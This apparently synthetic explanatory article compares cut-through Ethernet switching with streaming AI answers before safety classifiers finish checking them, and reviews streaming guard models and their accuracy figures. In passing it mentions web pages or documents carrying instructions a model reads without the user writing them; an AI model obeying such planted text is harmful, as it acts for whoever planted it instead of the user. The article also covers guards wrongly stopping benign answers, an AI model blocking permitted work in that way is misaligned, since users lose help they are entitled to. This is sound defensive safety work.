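# Streaming AI Text Before Safety Checks Finish: Is Cut-Through Forwarding a Sound Model?

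## Network frames, streamed text and the question of when to check

In cut-through forwarding, a network switch starts sending a frame, or unit of data, onward before the whole frame has arrived, and so before it can check the frame for corruption. AI chat services do something similar when they stream an answer, showing it word by word while a safety classifier is still checking it. In both systems, a frame or answer can fail its check after part of it has been sent, and someone then has to deal with that part.

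### Frames and switches

An Ethernet link carries data in units called frames, which have a fixed layout. The first six bytes hold the destination device's address, the next six hold the sender's address, and two more usually indicate the type of contents. Then come the payload, normally 46 to 1,500 bytes, and a four-byte checksum. The sender computes the checksum from everything before it in the frame, and the receiver repeats the computation. If the results differ, the frame was altered along the way, perhaps by a bad connector, and the receiver discards it. Ethernet does not repair or resend the frame, but higher-level protocols such as TCP (Transmission Control Protocol) can detect the missing data and send it again.

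A switch joins several links. It reads the destination address of each incoming frame, looks up which port leads there, and sends the frame out of that port. The lookup needs only the first six bytes, so the switch can start it while the rest of the frame is still arriving, as O'Reilly's *Cut-Through Versus Store-and-Forward Operation* points out. The switch can't complete the integrity check until it has received the whole frame.

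In store-and-forward switching, the cautious method, the switch holds the entire frame in memory, computes its checksum, and forwards the frame only if the result matches the checksum at the end. A corrupted frame therefore gets no further than the first switch it reaches. According to Cisco's *Cut-Through and Store-and-Forward Ethernet Switching for Low-Latency Environments*, the method had no name until cut-through forwarding appeared in the early 1990s and engineers needed to distinguish the two. Store-and-forward later became the norm in Ethernet. Holding the whole frame also lets the switch receive at one speed and send at another, and check any field against its access rules.

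A store-and-forward switch adds delay because it waits for the whole frame to arrive. A full-size frame of 1,518 bytes, or 12,144 bits, takes about 12 microseconds to arrive on a link running at one gigabit per second and about 1.2 microseconds at ten gigabits per second. Each store-and-forward switch on the path adds at least that much delay. In most settings nobody notices. Cisco gives the example of an application that takes 20 milliseconds to respond, for which a switch delay of 20 microseconds is a thousandth of the total. The delay starts to matter in high-performance computing, where many machines work on one problem and must exchange messages within about 10 microseconds. This is the main argument for cut-through forwarding, in which the switch doesn't wait for the whole frame and leaves the receiving device to discard bad ones.

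### Tokens, streaming and guards

A language model generates text in tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark; OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the English average at about four characters, so that 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. The model produces them one after another. Given the prompt and all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it, and repeats the whole procedure until it generates an end marker or reaches a length limit. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025), a paper on privacy leaks, writes the step as

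x_{i+1} ~ p_θ(· | x_1, …, x_i),

where x_i is the i-th token and p_θ is the probability distribution that a model with parameters θ assigns to what comes next. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a long answer takes a while to produce however fast the network is. And until the model has finished, nobody knows for certain how long the answer will be or where it is heading.

A serving layer, the software that takes in requests and sends out answers, sits between the model and the outside world. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* explains that the company's programming interface, by default, generates the entire output and returns it in a single response. If the developer turns streaming on, the interface sends a series of small messages over an open connection. One announces that the response has begun, many more each carry the next piece of text, and a last one marks completion. The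 client, which may be a web page, a phone app or another program, adds each piece to what it already has. Release is the moment a piece leaves the service's control and reaches the client.

A guard is a classifier that predicts whether text breaks a policy. Some guards are separate models that take the text as input. The guard models in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for instance, label text as safe, controversial or unsafe and assign it to a category such as violence, self-harm or personal information. Whoever deploys them decides whether "controversial" counts as a violation. Other guards attach to the generating model. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes as input a language model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it generates each token. This guard has about 16 million trainable parameters, and the main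 model it attaches to has 8 billion.

A guard produces only a score or a label. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) leaves the action to the surrounding application, which may stop the stream, replace the rest of the answer with a safe completion, or let the answer finish and send it to review.

### What the guard can look at

A service can put a guard to work on the prompt, on the finished answer, or on the answer as it grows.

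The prompt is the easiest text to check because it is complete before the model writes anything, so there is nothing yet to leak. But a prompt is a poor guide to its answer. Lenin and colleagues describe a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns, several paragraphs in, into a synthesis route. They also point out that web pages and documents the model reads along the way may carry instructions the user never wrote. Harmful prompts can also get benign answers. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, assembled about 29,000 prompts with answers, and of the 18,768 answers to harmful prompts, 6,091 were benign. Another 160 answers were harmful although their prompts were not. These proportions reflect how the researchers built the collection (some of the answers came from a model without the usual safety training), so they can't be used to estimate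 rates in live traffic. They do show that a guard that checks only the prompt will block some acceptable answers and miss some harmful ones.

A guard that checks the finished answer can judge it as a whole, an approach Li and colleagues call full detection. They point out that if the service shows text immediately, harmful output reaches the user before the service can withdraw it, and if the service holds the text until the check is done, the user has to wait. Holding the entire answer is full buffering, the counterpart of store-and-forward. A developer who streams from OpenAI's interface and requests moderation scores with the text avoids the wait but risks showing harmful output, because OpenAI supplies the scores only once the full output is available. OpenAI also warns in its guide that streamed output is harder to moderate, because partial answers may be harder to evaluate.

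The remaining option is to check the answer while the model is still writing it. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes each checking scheme by the token positions at which the guard runs. For an answer of T tokens, a single check on the finished answer has the schedule (T), and a check on every token has the schedule (1, 2, …, T). SentGuard's own guard runs at the end of each sentence, which gives it more context than a single token would and lets it run before the full answer is finished.

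The guard's schedule alone does not determine how safe the arrangement is, because when the guard runs and when the service releases text are separate settings. A service could check every token and still release each one before its verdict comes back. Yu and colleagues pair their sentence-by-sentence schedule with a small buffer that keeps each sentence from the user until the guard has cleared it, while the model generates the next one. Wei and colleagues' guard also checks each token before its release.

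### The shared problem

In both systems, the verdict depends on material that has not yet arrived, and waiting for it adds delay. A frame cannot be verified until it ends because its checksum covers the whole frame and comes last. Partial text is hard to judge because its meaning can depend on what follows. Lenin and colleagues give the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. A guard that stops the text here will cut off some legitimate explanations, while one that waits for certainty may let the procedure through. Lenin and colleagues count these as two errors that streaming adds to ordinary false alarms and misses: stopping an answer that would have stayed safe, and stopping a harmful one too late.

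*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes two options for a service whose guard reads only complete texts. The service can hold the response back until moderation finishes, which adds delay, or it can display tokens before the decision is final, in which case the user may see unsafe content in the meantime.

Networks and text differ most obviously in the size of the delay. An answer of 300 words is about 400 tokens. If the model generates 50 tokens a second (a round figure for illustration), full buffering makes the reader wait eight seconds, plus whatever time the guard needs. That is more than 600,000 times as long as the 12 microseconds the switch in the earlier example waited for its frame. A standard frame also has a maximum size, so an engineer can work out the longest possible wait in advance, whereas a long answer may run to several times 400 tokens.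 On most Ethernet networks, waiting for the whole frame adds almost no noticeable delay, which helps to explain why it became the default there. In a chat service, waiting for the whole answer removes the quick start that streaming is meant to provide, so the pressure to release text early is stronger.

### Pairing the parts

Cut-through forwarding can serve as a model for streamed text only if each part of the network has a counterpart that does the same job. The table lists the natural pairs. The error mark, which appears in the second half of the table, is a signal at the end of a frame for the receiver to discard that frame.

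| In the network | In the AI service | What the pairing assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Answer | A fault anywhere spoils the whole unit |
| Switch | Serving layer | Passing data on is a separate job from judging it |
| Checksum | Guard | A definite test separates good from bad |
| Error mark | Stop signal | The signal covers everything already sent |
| Destination device | Client or reader | The receiver can discard the data before using it |
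| Retransmission | Regeneration | A good version exists to send instead |

Every row is a hypothesis to test, and several are open to doubt. One row, for example, compares a frame to an answer. One flipped bit is enough for a device to discard a frame, but in Li and colleagues' collection, fewer than half the sentences in the harmful answers were themselves harmful, so a reader might reasonably want to keep the rest.

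A guard is also a poor match for a checksum. Any two devices that compute the checksum of the same frame get the same number, but guards give verdicts that differ from one another and from the labels people assign to test data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that one widely used guard, WildGuard, matched the labels of one benchmark well but was far too strict for another, because the two benchmarks follow different policies.

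In retransmission, the sender still has the original frame and sends it again. A model that has written a harmful answer has no correct original to resend, so it can only generate another answer, which may be no better. Of the actions Lenin and colleagues list, the closest to retransmission is replacing the rest of the answer with a safe completion.

The table groups the client and the reader in one cell as the destination. The client is a program that can delete text on command, but the reader is a person who may have read the text by then.

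### The question

A service can compromise between full buffering and immediate release by keeping a lookahead window, which holds the newest text that the model has generated and the user has not yet received. With a window of W tokens, the service releases a token only after the model has produced W more and the guard has not flagged a problem. Setting W to zero removes the deliberate delay, while a window as long as the answer amounts to full buffering. If the guard flags harmful text only after the text has left the window, the service can still attempt retraction by removing or replacing what the client already has.

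The question is whether a lookahead window plus retraction can protect users as well as full buffering does, with a much shorter wait. Both parts of that question need to be defined more precisely.

Full buffering stops only the harmful text that the guard recognises in a complete answer, and guards make mistakes even then. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the largest full-answer guard averaged an F1 score of 83.9 out of 100 on seven English benchmarks of model answers, using the better of its strict and loose settings on each. F1 combines the share of harmful answers the guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The fair comparison for a window with retraction is therefore the same guard checking the complete answer. Text that this guard would have blocked should not reach the reader or, on a weaker standard, should not stay on the reader's screen. Retraction can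 meet only the weaker standard, and how much the difference matters depends on what the text is and who receives it.

The wait is the time before the first words appear, plus any later pauses while the guard catches up. If the model generates 50 tokens a second and the guard keeps pace, a 20-token window delays the first words by 0.4 seconds, compared with eight seconds for buffering the full 400-token answer.

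## How cut-through forwarding works and how bad frames are marked

### One frame through a switch

Suppose a server sends a 1,500-byte frame to a cut-through switch. The switch could start forwarding the frame after reading the destination address in the first six bytes, but in practice it reads a little further. The switches Cisco describes read at least the first 14 bytes, which hold the destination address, the source address and the type of contents, and use the type to decide whether to read more. If the frame carries internet traffic and the network's owner has set filtering rules, the switch reads on to byte 54, where the standard internet and TCP headers end, and applies the rules. Simpler designs read all 54 bytes even when there are no rules to apply.

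A cut-through switch checks a frame's header before forwarding it, so it can reject the frame for a problem that shows there, such as a forbidden sender, but it can't yet reject it for damage. InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, has the same limitation. According to O'Reilly's *Data Packet Check*, most InfiniBand devices would detect an invalid channel number shortly after a packet starts, because that field is near the front, but they can't detect a checksum error until the end.

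If the chosen port is free, the switch starts sending the frame while the rest is still arriving, and it updates its own running checksum as the bytes pass. The checksum is a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC. The sender treats the frame as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed 33-bit number using arithmetic without carries, and appends the 32-bit remainder. The division proceeds bit by bit, so the switch needs only a 32-bit register and not a copy of the frame. The switch can't use a partial result to check the frame, because the value to compare it with is in the frame's last four bytes.

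If those four bytes don't match, most of a long frame has already left the switch. Dell's *What is CRC Stomping* (2022), which explains how Cisco's Nexus switches behave, notes that it is then too late to drop the frame. But the output runs slightly behind the input, so the switch still holds the last few bytes and can change them to mark the frame as bad.

Damage can also affect the address, and the switch may then send the frame out of the wrong port before it detects the error. *Cut-Through Forwarding (CTF) among Ethernet networks* (Specht, Woods and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for the IEEE committee that writes the Ethernet standards, lists this among the method's difficulties.

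### How much time it saves

A link running at R bits per second takes L/R seconds to deliver a frame of L bits. On a path with N switches, all of whose links run at the same speed, the total time is

store-and-forward: (N + 1) · L/R

cut-through: L/R + N · h/R,

where h is the number of bits each switch reads before it starts sending. Both formulas leave out the time for looking up the address and for the signal to travel along the cable. For a frame of 1,500 bytes at 10 gigabits per second, L/R is 1.2 microseconds, so three store-and-forward switches add 3.6 microseconds. Three cut-through switches that read 14 bytes each add about 0.03.

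| Bytes read before sending | Added by one switch | Added by three switches |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (addresses and type) | 0.011 µs | 0.034 µs |
| 54 (through the TCP header) | 0.043 µs | 0.13 µs |
| 64 (fragment-free) | 0.051 µs | 0.15 µs |
| 1,500 (the whole frame) | 1.2 µs | 3.6 µs |

Real switches also need time for internal processing. Cisco puts the latency of its cut-through switches at two or three microseconds, so the reading time in the first rows of the table is a small part of the total. Cut-through forwarding saves more time on larger frames. Some data centres use 9,000-byte frames, which take 7.2 microseconds to arrive at this speed, and a cut-through switch starts forwarding them as quickly as short ones.

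Cut-through forwarding saves much less time now that links are faster. On the original 10-megabit Ethernet, according to O'Reilly, a full-size frame took about 1.2 milliseconds to arrive, and the destination address was complete after 11.2 microseconds. A store-and-forward switch then added a thousand times as much delay as it does at 10 gigabits. According to Cisco, though, cut-through forwarding faded in the late 1990s mainly because customers wanted filtering and traffic priorities, which the early cut-through chips handled badly. Better chips had also made store-and-forward switches nearly as fast. Cisco's 2008 white paper accompanied a new line of cut-through switches that supported filtering and traffic priorities.

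There is still a strong case for cut-through forwarding in long chains of switches. Specht and colleagues describe factory machines wired in a line, each with a small switch inside, where a control message may cross 64 switches or more. These networks often run at only 100 megabits per second, because the devices have little power and space and sometimes have to use old wiring. At that speed, a 500-byte message takes 40 microseconds to arrive at each switch. If the controller repeats its cycle every millisecond and a third of that time is available for the journey, store-and-forward delays fill it after about eight switches. For a 64-switch path at the same speed, with the largest frames and no competing traffic, they calculate that cut-through forwarding reduces the longest end-to-end delay to 5% of the store-and-forward figure.

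### When the switch has to wait anyway

Competing traffic removes much of that advantage. When other frames shared the links in the 64-switch example, the longest delay under cut-through forwarding was still 68% of the store-and-forward figure, or 54% if urgent frames could interrupt less urgent ones. If the output port is busy with another frame, the switch has to store the new frame until the port is free, and by then it may well have received all of it.

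A difference in link speed can force the same wait. If a switch immediately forwarded a frame arriving at one gigabit per second onto a ten-gigabit link, it would finish sending each bit long before the next one arrived, leaving gaps in the middle of the frame. In principle the switch could start once it held nine-tenths of the frame, since the rest would arrive in time. But the Ethernet header usually doesn't give the frame's length, so the switch waits for all of it. When a frame goes from a fast link to a slow one, the switch can start sending at once and buffer the surplus at the output.

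Extreme Networks, another switch maker, uses store-and-forward in these cases, for frames that must leave through several ports at once, and on ports where the owner has capped traffic. All its switches use store-and-forward by default. So even a switch in cut-through mode holds many frames in full, especially on a busy network. Cisco says a cut-through switch in this position works like a store-and-forward one.

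### How a switch marks a bad frame

On Ethernet, a cut-through switch usually marks a bad frame by deliberately giving it a wrong checksum, which engineers call stomping. Dell explains that the switch overwrites the checksum with a well-known sequence that identifies the frame as corrupt. If the next device is another cut-through switch, it detects the sequence, counts the frame and passes it on. The first store-and-forward switch on the path drops the frame. If there is none, the destination drops it.

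A damaged frame already has a wrong checksum, but stomping still matters when a switch alters the frame on its way through. A Cisco troubleshooting note describes a switch that removes a four-byte tag from a short frame, pads the frame to 60 bytes and then adds a checksum to bring it to 64. If the contents were damaged on arrival and the switch computed the new checksum normally, the checksum would match the damaged contents and the destination would accept them. Stomping prevents this and also shows later switches that the damage happened earlier on the path.

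Switches use the same method for frames that are too long. The Nexus 5000 starts sending a frame before it can determine the frame's length, so it cuts an overlong frame off at the permitted maximum and stomps the checksum, according to Cisco's troubleshooting guide for that switch.

These practices came from manufacturers. In a 2021 tutorial, Specht and colleagues noted that the IEEE standards did not cover cut-through forwarding and that some products cut a bad frame short while others only marked it. They argued for a common standard partly because devices from different makers need to handle late-detected errors the same way.

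Fibre Channel, a type of network that connects servers to storage, marks bad frames in a separate field, a four-byte code that follows the checksum and ends the frame. INCITS's *Fibre Channel Framing and Signaling* (2015), a draft of the official standard, defines one code for an ordinary frame (EOFn) and another for the last frame of a sequence (EOFt). A switch port that detects an error replaces either code with EOFni, which marks the contents as invalid. Another code, EOFa, ends a frame that the transmitter broke off partway because of a malfunction. EOFni leaves the checksum unchanged, so later devices can detect both the original mismatch and the mark.

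The draft doesn't make clear whether cut-through switches may use EOFni. One line restricts it to a port that receives and decodes a complete frame before forwarding it, which taken literally would exclude them. Yet Virtana's *VirtualWisdom Health*, a guide to network monitoring, describes Brocade switches changing EOFn to EOFni on frames that they have already started to forward. The draft also makes it optional for the network to look for errors inside frames, so the destination has to check each frame itself, even one with an ordinary ending.

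InfiniBand has an equivalent mark. Each packet (InfiniBand's name for a frame) travels between two special characters. The receiving port uses them to tell whether a switch or router earlier in the path marked the packet bad, according to Safari Books Online's *Intro to the Packet Delimiters*. O'Reilly's *Packet Receive State Machine* explains that if a packet arrives while the receiving link is down or resetting, an end device discards it, but a switch may deliberately corrupt it and pass it on.

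PCI Express, which connects a computer's processor to its graphics cards, drives and other parts, repairs errors much closer to where they occur. Lattice Semiconductor describes two checksums. The first covers a single link, and if it fails, the receiving device rejects the packet and the previous device sends it again. The second travels unchanged from source to destination, so the last device can check the whole path. If the link check fails after a switch has begun forwarding a packet, the switch has to cancel the outgoing copy. Broadcom (2010), in a list of known faults in one of its switch chips, calls this a "Cut-Thru Cancellation Error" and gives as example causes a checksum error and a packet that ends with EDB, the PCI Express symbol for "end bad". The previous device can then supply a good copy without involving the original source.

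### Tracing the fault

Because cut-through switches forward damaged frames, one bad cable can produce error reports all over a network. *Chasing CRC Errors in a Data Center Fabric* (2020) describes an engineer who had just upgraded a data centre's links to 100 gigabits per second. The servers connected to "leaf" switches, and each leaf connected to "spine" switches that joined the leaves together. After the upgrade, someone complained about slow applications, and monitoring showed checksum errors on the leaf switches. The whole batch of new optical transceivers appeared to be faulty.

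The errors had a pattern, however. Every leaf but one was receiving bad frames, and each received them on only one of its two uplinks. All those uplinks led to the same spine switch. That spine was receiving bad frames from the one leaf that reported no errors, and sending bad frames to all the others. The cable from the clean-looking leaf was damaging frames in the upward direction only. The spine, working in cut-through mode, stomped their checksums and sent them on to leaves whose own links were fine. The engineer replaced one cable and the errors stopped. (The slow applications may have had some other cause.)

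Switches keep counters that help engineers find the faulty link. Brocade's *Fabric OS Troubleshooting and Diagnostics Guide* describes two of them. The counter crc_err records every frame that arrives with a wrong checksum, while crc_g_eof records only those that also arrive with a good ending. The first port to detect the damage increases both counters and then gives the frame a bad ending, so only crc_err rises at ports further along. A port where crc_g_eof is rising is therefore on the faulty link. Nexus switches make the same distinction, with one counter for bad frames that nobody has stomped yet and another for frames that arrive already stomped. Store-and-forward networks don't need this distinction. On Cisco's storage switches, for example, Virtana points out that a checksum error always comes from the link where it is detected.

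A switch can also use error counts to decide how to forward frames. In adaptive switching, a port normally works in cut-through mode, but the switch moves it to store-and-forward if its error rate rises too high. The switch then stops passing on damaged frames from that port, while clean links keep their low delay. This protects only later traffic, because the frames that pushed the count over the limit have already gone through. The method works because faults in cables and connectors tend to persist, so a port's past errors help predict later ones, which they wouldn't if errors hit links at random.

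### Is discarding at the destination as good?

Brocade, whose storage switches use cut-through forwarding, makes strong claims for its approach in a post comparing its products with Cisco's. It calls both methods of handling errors "100% reliable" and cites the Fibre Channel standard. It also says that a network recovers faster when the destination discards a bad frame than when a switch does.

INCITS's draft gives no reliability figure. It requires the destination to discard invalid frames, except in exchanges that the devices have agreed to run under what it calls Process policy, where the receiver may use the data anyway. The checksum catches any single burst of errors up to 32 bits long, but a completely scrambled frame would still pass by chance about once in 4.3 billion cases (2 to the power of 32). A store-and-forward switch relies on the same checksum, so it would miss the same errors.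 Destination checking can therefore be as reliable as checking in the switch, provided that the destination runs the check and acts on the result.

Whether marking bad frames speeds up recovery is harder to settle. Brocade argues that a destination that sees an invalid ending can start recovery immediately, whereas if a switch silently drops the frame, the destination waits until a timer in the storage protocol runs out, which can take tens of seconds. But the draft standard forbids the destination to respond to a frame marked EOFni. It also warns that the header of a corrupted frame may be wrong, so the destination can't be sure which exchange the frame belonged to. The mark therefore doesn't trigger a request for a new copy at this level. Higher-level software in the destination might still use the early warning, but Brocade gives no measurements. Virtana, which monitors both kinds of network,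 warns that frame errors on storage ports can cause timeouts of 30 seconds or more, and doesn't limit the warning to store-and-forward switches.

IBM's *Storage Area Network (SAN)* (2020) takes the opposite view, arguing that forwarding bad frames reduces performance twice, once when the network carries the bad frame and again when the source resends it. The resending isn't specific to cut-through forwarding, since the source also has to resend a frame that a store-and-forward switch drops. The extra loss from cut-through forwarding is the capacity the bad frame uses between the switch and the destination, which is tiny on a healthy network.

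### Fragment-free forwarding and the 64-byte limit

Fragment-free forwarding is a compromise between the two methods. The switch starts sending a frame once it has received the first 64 bytes. ITWissen.info, an online technical reference, lists this method as a variant of cut-through forwarding for Ethernet. The 64-byte threshold comes from how early Ethernet worked.

On early Ethernet, many devices shared one cable. A device checked that the cable was idle before transmitting, but because signals take time to travel, two devices could both find it idle, start sending, and garble each other's frames. In the worst case, the two devices are at opposite ends of the network, separated by a one-way travel time of τ. The first device starts sending at time zero, and the second starts at almost τ, just before the first signal arrives. The signals collide, and the disturbance takes another τ to travel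 back, so the first device may not detect the collision until 2τ after it started sending.

If its frame were very short, it would have finished by then and would wrongly treat the frame as successfully sent. To prevent this, Ethernet's designers limited the size of the network so that the round trip would fit within 512 bit times, the time needed to send 512 bits (51.2 microseconds at 10 megabits per second). They also set the minimum frame length at 512 bits, or 64 bytes, so devices pad anything shorter. A sender is therefore still transmitting whenever it detects a collision. It then stops, leaving a fragment shorter than 64 bytes on the cable.

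A switch that has received 64 bytes of a frame can be sure that no normal collision has cut it short. This limit is principled because Ethernet's rules fix the latest moment at which such a collision can occur. A lookahead window for text would need a comparable limit on how late harm can first appear.

Waiting for 64 bytes catches only frames that end before that point. The switch doesn't check what the bytes contain, so it forwards a frame with a flipped bit in byte 20 just as it would one with a flipped bit in byte 1,000. On a full-size frame of 1,518 bytes, about 96% of the contents haven't arrived when the switch starts sending. The method also misses late collisions, which happen after the first 64 bytes, for example when a network is longer than the rules allow.

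Modern Ethernet links usually connect just two devices and have a separate path in each direction. Frames cannot collide on such a link, so waiting for 64 bytes adds delay and only catches the occasional short frame caused by some other fault. Specht and colleagues calculated the longest end-to-end delay for 128-byte frames crossing 64 switches at 100 megabits per second with no competing traffic. Switches that forwarded after reading the addresses and a tag cut the delay to 25% of the store-and-forward figure, while switches that waited for 64 bytes cut it to 59%. For the largest frames the gap was small, 5% against 8%, because 64 bytes is a much smaller part of a long frame.

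### What makes cut-through forwarding safe

Cut-through forwarding moves the full check to the destination instead of doing away with it. Whether that is safe depends on five conditions.

1. The destination holds the whole frame before it hands anything to an application. Network hardware commonly works this way. A PCI Express controller described in Efinix's *Transaction Layer* stores incoming data and reads a packet out only when all of it has arrived. Intel's *RX Malformed Packet Handling* describes an Ethernet receiver that raises its error flag on the last segment of a malformed packet, which would be of little use to a program that had already acted on the earlier segments. Bad frames once had a cost even when the host threw them away, because each arrival interrupted its processor. Cisco notes that network cards now discard them in hardware.

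2. The destination obeys the mark. Nobody can call back the bytes that a switch has sent, and if the address was damaged, they may have reached a machine that was never supposed to get them. The network depends on that machine to throw them away. The Process policy in Fibre Channel is a deliberate exception, and it leaves the decision about damaged data to the receiver.

3. An intact copy exists, and some device will send it. On Ethernet, TCP usually does this from the original source, and on PCI Express the previous device on the path does it. The second attempt carries exactly the same data as the first, so it has every chance of succeeding once the disturbance has passed.

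4. Errors are rare, and nobody is causing them on purpose. In the 1990s, poor connectors and frequent collisions filled some networks with bad frames, and cut-through switches spread them further. Cisco argued in 2008 that better cabling had largely solved this. Newer Fibre Channel links go further and repair damage as it arrives. In a draft of the next version of the standard, INCITS (2017) requires receivers on one type of link to correct up to 7 wrong symbols in each block of 528. None of this would stop an attacker. The checksum uses no secret key, so anyone who can alter a frame can also compute a new checksum to match.

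5. The checksum is close to decisive. It misses very little accidental damage and never rejects an undamaged frame. Because the result doesn't depend on which device computes it, the destination can catch a bad frame even if every switch on the way failed to mark it, as long as none of them replaced the checksum with one that fits the damaged contents.

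## How classifiers judge unfinished text

A guard for streamed text has to classify each prefix, meaning the part of the answer generated so far. A guard trained on finished answers can be rerun each time the answer grows. It still catches most harmful answers this way, but it also stops many safe ones.

### Guards trained on finished answers

Li and colleagues measured the problem with four ordinary classifiers. They trained each one on complete answers, then tested it on complete answers and on every prefix. In the prefix test, an answer counted as harmful once the classifier had flagged a set number of its prefixes. They used whichever number from one to ten worked best for each classifier. The table gives macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign answers, and the share of benign answers each classifier wrongly flagged.

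| Classifier | Macro F1, complete answers | Macro F1, prefixes | Benign answers flagged, complete | Benign answers flagged, prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (0.4 billion parameters) | 96.44 | 93.21 | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 95.74 | 88.77 | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 98.19 | 87.79 | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 92.75 | 78.60 | 6.7% | 36.8% |

The largest classifier stopped more than a third of the benign answers when it judged prefixes. It also caught 98.4% of the harmful ones, up from 92.3% on complete text, so its score fell only because of false alarms.

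Classifiers misjudge unfinished text partly because they learned from finished text. A warning cut off just after it names the danger looks different from anything in their training. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guard that blocks the phrase "how to overdose" at its last word, even when the passage is about preventing overdoses. Repeated checks also give the classifier more chances to be wrong. A finished answer gets one verdict, whereas a 400-token answer checked at every token gets 400, and a handful of wrong ones is enough to stop it.

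Where the text breaks off may also matter. Wei and colleagues adapted several guards to a set of generated answers and compared a single verdict at the end with checks every ten tokens, where one alarm was enough to flag the answer. With the repeated checks, the F1 for unsafe answers fell from 92.4 to 85.5 for Llama Guard 4, a full-text guard from Meta, and from 92.5 to 82.9 for the sentence-by-sentence SentGuard. On three public datasets, where SentGuard ran at sentence ends, repeated checks scored slightly higher than a single final one. This isn't a controlled comparison because the datasets differ, but it suggests that cutting text mid-sentence causes some of the drop.

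### Learning from labelled tokens

To train a guard on prefixes, researchers need to know which parts of an answer are harmful, but most safety datasets only label whole answers. Li and colleagues added finer labels to FineHarm, their collection of about 29,000 prompts and answers. A language model split each answer into sentences and marked the harmful ones. In those sentences, the researchers labelled every noun, verb and adjective as harmful and function words, such as prepositions and conjunctions, as benign.

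They used these labels to train the Streaming Content Monitor, a Qwen2.5 model with two scoring heads. One head gives each token t a score c_t, the probability that it contributes to harm, given the prompt and the answer so far. The other reads the state at the last token and gives a score c_hol for the whole answer. Training minimises

A classifier can be trained to score both individual tokens and the whole text with the loss L = α · L_tok + (1 − α) · L_hol + β · L_logic. L_tok and L_hol are the token-level and whole-text losses, and α sets their relative weight. The third term, L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol · max c_t), is weighted by β and penalizes a high whole-text score c_hol when no token score c_t is high.

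L_tok and L_hol are the ordinary classification losses for tokens and whole answers, and α and β are weights. L_logic is large when the whole answer has a high score but none of its tokens do, so it trains the token head to flag at least one token in every answer that the whole-answer head scores as harmful. After training, the researchers discard the whole-answer head. The idea is that the token head has by then learned, to some degree, to anticipate how a text will continue. Training without L_logic lowered macro F1 from 97.91 to 92.53 for the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor, but only from 97.45 to 96.13 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

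The monitor uses a rule called delay-k, which stops an answer once k of its tokens have scored above a threshold. As k increased, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues suggest a low k for a children's service and a higher one for customer support, where needless interruptions are a bigger problem. The flagged tokens don't have to be adjacent and the count never resets, so a long benign answer has more chances to collect k false flags than a short one. Because of the way tokens are labeled, four flagged tokens may be just the nouns and verbs of a single sentence.

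With k set to 4, the 7-billion-parameter monitor reached a macro F1 of 97.45, against 78.60 for the ordinary classifier of the same size on prefixes. That gap is partly due to a weak baseline, since the ordinary 7-billion model did worse than the 1.5-billion one even on complete answers. At 1.5 billion parameters, the monitor scored 97.91, close to the ordinary classifier's 98.19 on the full text. The monitor read 18% of an answer's tokens on average before stopping it, and caught about half of the harmful answers within their first tenth.

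The labels probably make these scores look better than they would be in use. Li and colleagues kept a benign answer only if the labelling model judged every sentence benign, and a harmful answer only if it judged at least one sentence harmful. The number of benign answers fell from 29,564 to 16,245, while the number of harmful answers fell by only about 9%. The paper describes no other filter that would explain the loss of benign answers. If this filter does explain it, the answers removed were those with a suspicious-looking sentence, on which a streaming guard is most likely to raise a false alarm.

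The monitor does less well on other people's data. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 74.5 for unsafe answers on three public benchmarks of model answers. On FineHarm it scored 97.2. Streaming isn't the main reason for the difference, because the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, a strong full-text guard, averaged only 77.7 on the same three benchmarks. The benchmarks follow different policies from FineHarm and contain different kinds of answers.

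### Finding the onset or forecasting it

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, is trained to find the first token at which an answer becomes harmful, called the onset. One head classifies the user's prompt and another classifies each token of the answer, using the same labels and categories as the full-text guard.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a way to locate onsets without asking people to mark tokens. For each prefix of an unsafe answer, several language models wrote continuations, and the full-text Qwen3Guard judged the results. A prefix became a candidate if at least 85% of its continuations were unsafe or controversial. This test alone would overstate the risk, because some models write harmful continuations of harmless text, so a larger model also judged the prefix by itself, with instructions not to guess what came next. The onset is the first token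 at which both tests flag the prefix, and every later token is also labeled unsafe.

The guard raises an alarm only when it flags two tokens in a row. On seven English benchmarks of answers, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the full-text guard of the same size. It also uses much less compute than a full-text guard that reprocesses the whole answer so far every 32 tokens. For a 1,024-token answer, such a guard would process 16,896 tokens, while the streaming guard processes each token once.

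Kavumba and colleagues ask a different question of each prefix. Their guard, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be:

V(x, y_≤t) = E[ O(x, y_≤t followed by a continuation) ],

where x is the prompt, y_≤t is the answer up to token t, O is a safety score between 0 and 1 for a completed answer, and E is the average over plausible continuations. To produce training targets, four language models each wrote four continuations of a prefix, and the researchers averaged the 16 scores. The words "To build a bomb, first you must" contain no instructions yet, so a guard that looks for the onset may pass them. StreamGuard should give them a high score, because most continuations would be harmful.

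The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard averaged 81.9 F1 on six benchmarks of answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 80.4 in its strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, and the full-text guard scored 83.6. On benign answers that share much of their wording with harmful requests, StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%.

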